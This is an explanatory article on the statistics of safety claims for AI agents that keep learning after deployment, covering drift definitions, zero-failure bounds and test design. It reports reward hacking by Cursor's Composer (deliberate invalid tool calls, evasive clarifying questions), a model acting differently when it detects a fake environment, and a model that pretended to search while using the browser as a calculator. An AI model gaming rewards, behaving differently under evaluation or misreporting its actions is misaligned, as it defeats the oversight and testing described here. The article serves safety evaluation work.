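# Statistical Evidence for the Safety of AI Agents That Keep Learning After Deployment

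## What does it mean to claim zero drift or zero violations?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by editing files, steering a vehicle or handling a customer's refund. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have mostly trained the network, frozen its weights, tested it and then released it. A learning agent's policy, however, keeps changing after release, because experience from real use changes its weights, its stored memory or its instructions.

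Developers of AI agents that keep learning after deployment sometimes report that an agent's policy has not drifted, or that the agent has committed no safety violations. Whether the evidence supports these claims depends largely on how often and in which situations the agent was tested, and how much it has changed since. But each claim can mean several things, and evidence that establishes it in one sense can be worthless in another.

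### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Composer, a model from the software company Cursor, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model specialised for software engineering that plans long tasks and carries them out with tools. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on its own users. In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program gives an agent's actions numerical rewards and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

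In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the live version of the policy and converts the users' responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the weights to increase the expected reward. Cursor checks the updated model for significant regressions using its test suites, including CursorBench, its own collection of real programming tasks. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 33 versions a week. Cursor updates the model this often because the training method works best on data from the version it is about to change, and each update makes the previous data stale.

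Cursor used the method earlier on Tab, its code-completion model, where the link from reward to policy is easy to follow. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain gave a simplified reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns +0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so training pushes the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25%, even though nobody programs that threshold into the policy. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

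Cursor ran A/B tests for Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. The rate at which the agent's edits survived in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. None of these figures measures safety, but the first two are relevant to drift. If those differences are real, the policy behaves differently from before, which was the purpose of training it.

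Some of the changes were unwelcome. Jackson and colleagues reported two episodes of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a gap in the scoring without doing what the developer wanted. The first involved the tools that Composer often has to call, for instance to read a file or run a command. The training system at first discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so a failed task with an invalid call carried no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. In the second episode, part of the reward came from the model's edits, and asking a clarifying question carried no penalty for bad code. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed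 the reward.

Whether these were safety violations depends on the rules written beforehand. A violation is an event that a written safety rule forbids. A trial is one unit of tested use, here a single programming task, and it either contains a violation or does not. If the rule forbids deleting files outside the project folder, an agent that asks questions and edits nothing never violates it, so this drift could even have lowered the number of violations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface it needed. An observer could call that resourceful or call it a breach, but it counts as a violation only if a rule already prohibited it.

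(SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product is now Grok Build. The cycle above is the one that Cursor described in March.)

### What a test of one version covers

A version is the policy as it stands between two updates, and a test result describes the version that was tested. This is obvious for a frozen model, which has only one version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a government institute that tests a model before release assumes users will get the same model. If the model learns in use, they get later versions that the institute didn't test.

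The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses requests for malware when evaluators test it. After release, users sometimes push back on refusals, usually for legitimate reasons. An update rule that rewards user satisfaction then gradually lowers the assistant's threshold for complying, with no attacker involved. Something similar happened with Composer's clarifying questions, where the reward had a gap and ordinary use moved the policy towards exploiting it.

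The essay also predicts that continual learning will leave no natural boundary between versions. Composer is easier to deal with because each version goes through a test suite before release and stays fixed while people use it. Time is the tighter constraint. If a thorough safety test took two weeks, Composer could be 67 versions ahead by the time the results came in.

The quick suite before each release may give a misleading score even for the version it tests. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training data had accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

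An agent can change even when its weights don't. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's state as a pair (θ, M), where θ is the weights and M is everything else that persists, such as memories and stored skills. The agent's actions depend on both. Suppose an agent with fixed weights stores the note "this user is happy for old branches to go". The next time it gets a request to tidy up, it deletes the branches without asking, although it responded differently to the same request last week.

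Some writers treat updating an agent's memory as less burdensome than changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents that learn through an external memory, lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of changing weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also separates the two, because a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good argument that memory is easier to repair, but the old test results still describe the agent without the new memory. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, calls for version control and regression testing when learning changes a model's parameters. For test results to serve as evidence about a version, the version has to include the memory and instructions as well.

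Policy drift is a change in what the policy does in the same situations, measured against a fixed reference version. Environment shift is a change in the situations the agent meets, and it can happen even if the policy stays the same. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. In April 2026, a Composer user complained on Cursor's forum, in *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), that the model had begun going in circles and making superficial bug fixes. The user suspected the five-hourly updates but admitted not knowing the cause. The tasks might have become harder that week. The model's output is also partly random, so performance can vary even when the version hasn't changed.

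A developer can do better by keeping a frozen copy of the agent and giving it the same tasks as the learning agent, as Tan and colleagues do to measure the benefit of learning. Suppose the frozen copy completed 70% of tasks in January and completes 60% in June, while the learning agent completes 72% in June. The copy has not changed, so its ten-point fall is due to the tasks, sampling noise aside. The twelve-point gap between the two in June is due to the updates. These averages can still hide drift, because a gain on one kind of task can offset a loss on another.

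Every update makes the existing evidence less current, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that an agent should keep learning after release if the world is too complex to master in training and a trustworthy reward signal is still available. They give four reasons why a policy that was good at release does not stay good. The agent's own actions change its surroundings. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver, it changes where cars are available. Conditions also change for outside reasons such as wear or season, people revise the goals, and situations arise that were not in training. They answer the safety objection by arguing that a frozen policy either degrades, perhaps dangerously, or needs people to retrain it.

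The reply refutes the view that freezing an agent makes it safe. A robot arm with worn joints can start to hit things even if its weights never change. But the statistical difference remains, because the tester of a learning agent has to account for policy drift as well as the environment shift that also affects a frozen policy. Behdin and colleagues recommend continually monitoring safety constraints and keeping a fallback policy. They also advise practitioners to treat saved models "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This advice is hard to reconcile with the need for evidence, because without a record of versions nobody can tell which model was tested.

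### Four claims that go by the name "zero violations"

The weakest claim is that nobody observed a violation in some number of trials. If the detector works, sampling fully supports this claim, because it only describes trials already run. But it gives little information about the future. Suppose the violation rate, the probability that a trial drawn from real use contains a violation, is 1 in 1,000. An agent with this defect would still have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of completing 500 independent trials without a violation.

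A stronger claim is that the violation rate lies below a stated bound, at a stated level of confidence. Sampling is well suited to supporting such claims. About 3,000 trials without a violation support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, using a formula derived in the next section. "95% confidence" means that if the test were repeated many times, the method would produce a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The bound applies to the version that the tester sampled, under the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations that the agent meets in real use. A low but nonzero rate can still produce many violations. Cursor Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so if each request counts as a trial, a rate of one in a million would mean about 400 violations daily.

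In constrained reinforcement learning, the usual claim is about an average. The designer assigns a cost to unwanted events and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost per episode at or below a limit d (E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of one episode). If each collision has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a robot that has one collision in each of 100 episodes and none in another 900 has an average cost of 100/1,000 = 0.1, which satisfies the constraint. So does a robot that has 100 collisions in one episode and none in the other 999. A paper can truthfully report "no constraint violation" for either robot, because "violation" here means that the average exceeded the limit, not that a collision occurred.

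Sampling can estimate such an average, but poorly when the cost comes from a few rare episodes. If collisions occur in only one episode in 1,000, a test of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of seeing none and estimating the cost as zero. In theory, setting d = 0 rules out even rare costs, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. But a finite test cannot confirm that the average is exactly zero.

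The last claim is that a violation cannot happen, given certain assumptions. Suppose a filter checks every command that a coding agent issues and blocks any deletion outside the project folder. If the filter receives every command and interprets each one correctly, the forbidden deletion is impossible whatever the policy has learned, and it remains impossible after any update that doesn't change the filter. This claim has to be supported by a proof or by the way the system is built, because any number of clean trials is compatible with a small enough violation rate. Trials can still expose a false assumption, for example if a command reaches the disk without passing through the filter, and a single violation refutes the claim.

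### Three claims that go by the name "zero drift"

Read literally, zero drift could mean that the parameters have not changed. A developer can check this by comparing two files, without sampling. The claim is false after the first effective update to a system that learns through its weights. A system that learns through memory can behave differently while its parameters stay the same, as with the agent that deletes branches. Different parameters also don't imply different behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the file but none of the outputs.

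Identical actions would be closer to what people care about. This means that in every situation, the new version takes the same action as the reference version or, if the policy is partly random, chooses each action with the same probability. Sampling can refute this but cannot prove it. If two deterministic versions disagree in 1 situation out of 10,000, 10,000 random comparisons still have a 37% chance of finding no disagreement.

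The last meaning is a difference too small to matter. It is the only one of these meanings that a learning agent can realistically satisfy while it learns and that samples of its behaviour can support. Behdin and colleagues allow for something like it in a footnote, where an agent that stays "ε-close" to one policy, meaning within a small permitted distance ε, may count as having stopped its search. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes similar drift bounds, which require the agent to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it strays too far. In both cases, somebody has to choose the measure of distance and fix the margin before looking at the data. Cursor's check for significant regressions differs because it looks for lower scores, so it would let through any change in behaviour that the suites do not score.

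Whether a claim of zero drift is evidence of safety depends on the margin. Suppose a reference version commits a violation in 1 trial out of 100,000, and an update raises that to 10 while changing nothing else. The two versions differ in about 9 trials per 100,000, or 0.009%. With a margin of 0.1%, the update would count as free of meaningful drift, even though its violation rate is ten times the reference version's.

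## How many trials without a failure bound a violation rate?

A long run of trials without a violation is evidence of a low violation rate because an agent with a high rate would rarely produce such a run. If one version of an agent has a violation rate p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent and the rate stays constant. At a rate of 1 in 100, the probability of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is lower. So 300 clean trials support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the violation rate at 95% confidence.

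The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound can be approximated without a calculator. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 = −4.605 replaces ln 0.05, and the bound is about 4.6/n. The approximation is slightly too high, which makes it cautious. At 95% confidence, it gives 15% after 20 trials without a failure, where the exact formula gives 13.9%. After 50 trials it gives 6%, compared with the 5.8% that *Physical AI* quotes for robot tests.

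Medicine used the rule of three long before anyone tested AI agents with it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983, and Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' reports of zero deaths from keyhole operations. None of the published series that Eypasch collected contained a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 (about 750 patients, by the rule of three) or 12 in 100 (about 25 patients).

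The table gives the number of clean trials needed for a range of violation rates. The last column shows how long the test for 95% confidence would take at 1,000 trials a day.

| Upper bound on the violation rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Duration at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
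| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 820 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 8,200 years |

The bounds in the upper rows are readily achievable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that discussions of AI testing tend to neglect this. If a model safely handled all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set for language models, the bound on its violation rate for similar requests would be about 0.6%, which is below 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would take nearly six times as many requests.

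Most testers can't run enough trials to reach the lower rows, but Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day, would complete three billion in about eight days. The version would have to stay fixed throughout, and something would have to check every request. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) makes perfect failure detection a condition of using this mathematics, because n in the formula counts trials without a violation, and a trial in which nobody noticed a violation may still have had one.

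The table's bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), shrinks as n grows but is positive for every finite n. Ladkin (2015) concludes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that statistical evaluation alone is insufficient for a safety requirement that something must not happen.

A published rate of 0% may not mean that no violations were observed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of results reported by AI developers, notes that 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention does not identify a count. Four violations in 1,000 trials and none in 20 are both 0% to the nearest percent, but their upper bounds are about 0.9% and 14%.

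### When the test contains violations

A test with violations in it still gives a bound. The question becomes which rate would make a result this good or better, meaning k violations or fewer, happen only 5% of the time. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials contain the violations. When p is small and n is large, only the expected number of violations, m = np, matters, and the Poisson distribution gives a simpler equation:

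e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0 this is e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = 3.00, which is the rule of three again. With one violation it is e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74. If an agent commits one violation in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound is 4.74/1,000, or about 0.47%. For two violations the numerator is 6.30, and for three it is 7.75.

Some papers report higher bounds than these because they use two-sided intervals. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tested robot skills on 100 episodes each, gives an upper limit of 3.6% for no safety aborts and 5.4% for one, compared with 3.0% and 4.7% from the formulas above. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the equation. Only the upper end matters for a safety claim, so a one-sided bound is the natural choice, as long as the tester states which kind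 it is.

### A strict test often fails a good agent

Suppose a developer has promised a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 and runs 3,000 trials, with any violation counting as a failed test. An agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, as intended. An agent at half the limit has 1.5 expected violations in the test, so it passes with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. An agent at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To pass 97% of the time, an agent needs a violation rate of a hundredth of the limit.

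*Compile Once, Run Cheap* required a robot skill to succeed in at least 95 of 100 episodes, with no safety aborts in any of them. An abort occurred if, for instance, the robot left its workspace or dropped an object. Twelve campaigns to develop a skill reached 95 successes, but five of them failed the exam only because of aborts, with between one and four each. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass the no-abort rule only 37% of the time. According to the paper, one of the rejections was probably bad luck, and another skill lies in a range where the rule is inconclusive. The rule also passed a skill that later aborted when the robot reused it. Its 100 episodes without an abort had not ruled out an abort rate of about 3%.

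A developer can make good agents more likely to pass the test, without making bad ones more likely to pass, by allowing some violations and running more trials. The trial counts below are for a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 trials, and an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing in every row.

| Violations allowed | Upper bound at 95% | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
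|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

Even with two and a half times as many trials, an agent whose true violation rate is half the limit still fails the test more often than it passes. An agent whose rate is far below the limit can pass with fewer trials, which is a good reason to promise a limit well above the agent's true rate.

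The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose a team plans 3,000 trials, sees one violation at trial 2,100, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials under the rule that allows one. An agent exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, so its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. That probability rises further if the team is willing to extend the test again after a second violation. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting for the repeated looks in the calculation. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing two robot policies that cut the number of trials by up to 32% without losing correctness or power.

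### Steps, tasks, hours and miles

A bound on a violation rate has to be stated per unit, such as per step or per task. Suppose a coding agent performs about 50 steps in each task, such as reading a file or running a command, and has completed 60 tasks without a violation. Its developer could report either 3,000 clean steps and a bound of 0.1% per step, or 60 clean tasks and a bound of 4.9% per task. The two bounds agree if the steps are independent, because an agent that violates a rule in 0.1% of steps then does so in 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9% of tasks, but the per-step figure sounds about fifty times safer. Steps within a task usually depend on each other, so the task is the safer unit to count.

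Developers' published zeros differ in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* audited a result from OpenAI that counted repeated runs of a single task and one from Anthropic that counted different tasks, each with 30 attempts. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of its attempts succeeded, and the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. Zero out of 30 runs of one task is little evidence about other tasks, while zero out of 30 tasks with 30 attempts each rests on 900 attempts. Putting n = 30 into the rule of three would give the same 10% bound for both, even though they support quite different claims.

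Hours or miles are suitable units for an agent that acts continuously, and tasks or requests for one that acts only when called on. Engineers have long made this distinction. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, limits the probability of failure per demand for functions such as an emergency shutdown, and the probability of failure per hour for functions that run all the time. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, demonstrating the strictest limit at 95% confidence would take 30,000 failure-free demands for an on-demand function and 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, for a continuous one. A single device can need both figures, as in their example of a household fuse, which has to conduct current continuously and also break the circuit on the rare occasions when the current is too high.

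### From one trial to a whole deployment

People who use an agent care less about its violation rate per trial than about whether it will commit a serious violation while they are using it. If the rate is p, the chance of at least one violation in m uses is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p equals the 95% upper bound from a test of n trials with no violations, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The chance is then 1 − 0.05^(m/n), which depends only on the ratio of deployment uses to test trials.

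Suppose a developer tests an agent on 3,000 refund requests without a violation, then deploys it to handle 300 requests a day. After one day, m/n is 0.1, and the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 26%. After ten days, the agent has handled as many requests in deployment as in the test, and the chance could be as high as 95%. These are the worst cases that the test does not rule out. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance over the ten days would be only 3%, but the developer cannot tell from the test whether the rate is that low.

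By the same formula, to bound the chance of any violation during a deployment at 5%, a test needs about 58 times as many trials without a failure as the deployment has uses (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4). A year of refunds is 109,500 requests, so the test would need about 6.4 million such trials. For a bound of 1%, the factor is 298.

With frequent updates, each test has to cover fewer requests, but the developer has to run more tests. If the refund agent got a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did in March, each version would handle about 62 requests. The 3,000-trial test would then put an upper bound of about 6% on the chance of a violation during one version's life. But the developer would have to run 3,000 fresh trials to cover those 62 requests, and another 3,000 for the next version five hours later.

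An upper bound also makes a poor estimate. Two agents with no failures in 300 and 3,000 trials have bounds of 1% and 0.1%, but those records give no reason to think the first agent is more dangerous. In drug safety, regulatory guidance uses 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such a cautious bound in a later decision can backfire, and recommends Bayesian methods, which combine the trial results with prior knowledge.

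*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that adding upper bounds together compounds their conservatism. Suppose an agent has ten safety rules, and the developer computes a bound of 0.1% for each from the same 3,000 clean trials. The bounds add up to 1%. But because no trial broke any rule, the rule of three applies directly to the event "at least one rule broken" and gives a bound of 0.1%. A developer who wants an overall figure should count violations of any kind from the start.

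### When the test would outlast the system

Showing that a serious harm is rare can take an impractical number of trials, as driving illustrates. In 2013, people died on US roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The distance is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

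Bounding the rate of more common harms takes much less driving. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. Showing that they match the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. The same fleet of a hundred cars could cover those distances in two months and one month, respectively.

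Even 275 million miles is a lower limit, since it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have 1.5 expected deaths over that distance and would pass only 22% of the time, just like the agent at half its limit. So Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance needed to show that a fleet is better than human drivers when deaths do occur:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

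Here λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement if the fleet really is better. If the fleet's rate is 20% lower than the human one, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but then the test fails to detect the improvement half the time. Small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, and an improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles.

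The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) reports that it had risen to 1.12 by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. Fleets have since driven many times the distance that Google's had by 2015, which changes what is practical, but the formulas are the same.

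Aviation has even stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most 1 in a billion. A computer that just meets this limit runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take on average to see one failure in life testing, where engineers run copies of a system under real conditions and record when they fail.

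| Copies on test | Expected test duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

The shortest possible test of this kind stops at the first failure, but it is a poor test. If the engineers allow a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target, they will accept a system that fails ten times as often more than half the time. Reducing the chance of accepting the worse system to 1% means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

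Butler and Finelli did find an exception. The test can be much shorter if the system gets few inputs in use and a tester can run each one quickly. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second has to fail on fewer than 3 in 10^15 of them to meet the target. A system that gets one input a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much, because slow systems usually take longer over each input, and checking an output often takes longer than producing it. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour has both problems. However, a developer can run thousands of copies of a program at once, while in 1993 cost rarely allowed more than ten copies of flight hardware on test.

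All of these figures assume that the failure probability stays constant. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if it varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, by putting the system into a state it would be in at that moment and testing it. This takes even more testing than the constant case, which they had already found infeasible for the most critical software. They had in mind a system that changes during a mission, but an agent that learns also changes over time, by design. Self-driving cars are an example, since their developers rely on driving experience to improve them, as Kalra told Congress.

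A constant rate matters because a clean test bounds the average rate over all the trials much more tightly than the rate at the end. Suppose an agent commits no violations in its first 2,900 trials, and then an update raises its violation rate to 1 in 100. It still has a 37% chance of completing the next 100 trials without a violation. Its developer would then report 3,000 clean trials and an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, although the agent's current rate is ten times that.

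## What must be true of the trials for the bound to hold?

Three thousand clean trials support a bound of 1 in 1,000 only if the trials are a random sample of real use, their outcomes are independent, and the checker detects every violation. The developer also must not have picked the version because it passed, and the agent must behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Real tests usually break several of these conditions, but a tester can often calculate how much higher the bound should be.

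### The test has to match real use

A test without violations bounds the violation rate only for the mix of situations tested, which may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a refund agent handles 3,000 test requests without a violation, but only 1% of them are in a foreign language, compared with 10% in real use. The 30 foreign-language test requests are compatible with a violation rate as high as 9.5% on such requests. At that rate, violations on foreign-language requests alone would affect 0.95% of all real requests, although the test seems to support a bound of 0.1%.

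The bound can be corrected when the mix of situations in the test differs from the mix in real use. For each kind of situation, let t be its share of the test, w its share of real use and v the agent's violation rate in it. The overall violation rate is the sum of t × v in the test and the sum of w × v in real use. If no kind of situation is more than r times as common in real use as in the test, the real rate is at most r times the test rate. Here r is 10, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. But no value of r is large enough if the test leaves out a kind of situation that occurs in real use. The agent could commit a violation every time that situation occurs, so if it makes up 2% of real use, the bound can't fall below 2%, however many other trials end without a violation.

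Sampling the trials from real use avoids this problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those responses to forecast the rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

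The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used the web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, compared with a predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So a representative sample of requests is not enough if the agent's tools work differently in the test.

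Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI found that 95% of predictions based on it fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor who allows for that much error has to raise a bound from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Even a perfect sample goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) assume a constant failure rate for a self-driving car only if its design is final and its surroundings don't change. If the car moves to another country, they treat its failure rate there as new and unknown.

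The bound is harder to apply to adversarial users, because it limits the average failure rate over situations that arrive at random, and an attacker chooses the situations. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the refund agent pay out wrongly. Ordinary customers will rarely trigger the fault, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time. An attacker who knows of no such fault can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

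The tester can instead treat a whole attack campaign as one trial, with fixed limits on time and attempts. If 60 independent campaigns by hired attackers all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 4.9%. The bound applies only to attackers like the hired ones, so it doesn't cover more skilled attackers or those who later invent a new method.

An agent's own actions also affect the situations it meets, as in Behdin and colleagues' example of a ride-hailing company whose assignments move its cars around. Recorded situations come from an earlier version of the agent, and the new version may lead users and systems into different ones. Williams and colleagues replace only the last response in a conversation, so their method can miss problems that build up over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments.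 The problem is probably worse for an agent that edits files over weeks. If an update makes it write longer and messier code, it will later have to work on that code, and its predecessor's records contain no such tasks. A bound for this agent needs trials long enough for its actions to affect its later tasks.

### Ten thousand episodes can count as 480

Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, so they carry less information than the same number of runs in different scenarios. Suppose a developer tests a warehouse robot in 100 simulated scenarios and runs each one 100 times. Score an episode 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and ρ the correlation between two episodes from the same scenario. The total score for a scenario with k episodes then has variance

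kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The first term on the left is the variance of k independent episodes. The second adds the covariance, ρσ², for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. So the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would estimate the average equally well. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.62% instead of 0.03%.

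The table shows how much depends on the number of scenarios, with 10,000 clean episodes and ρ = 0.2 in every row.

| Scenarios | Episodes in each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 200.8 | 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 20.8 | 481 | 0.62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 3,571 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

More runs of the same 100 scenarios would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, the number of scenarios divided by ρ.

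Effects of this kind are common in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a mathematics test that asks 250 questions in ten languages each, for 2,500 in total. The standard error was 1.88 times what it would be if all 2,500 questions were independent. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large, and the test gave only as much information as about 700 independent questions. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as independence would imply, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

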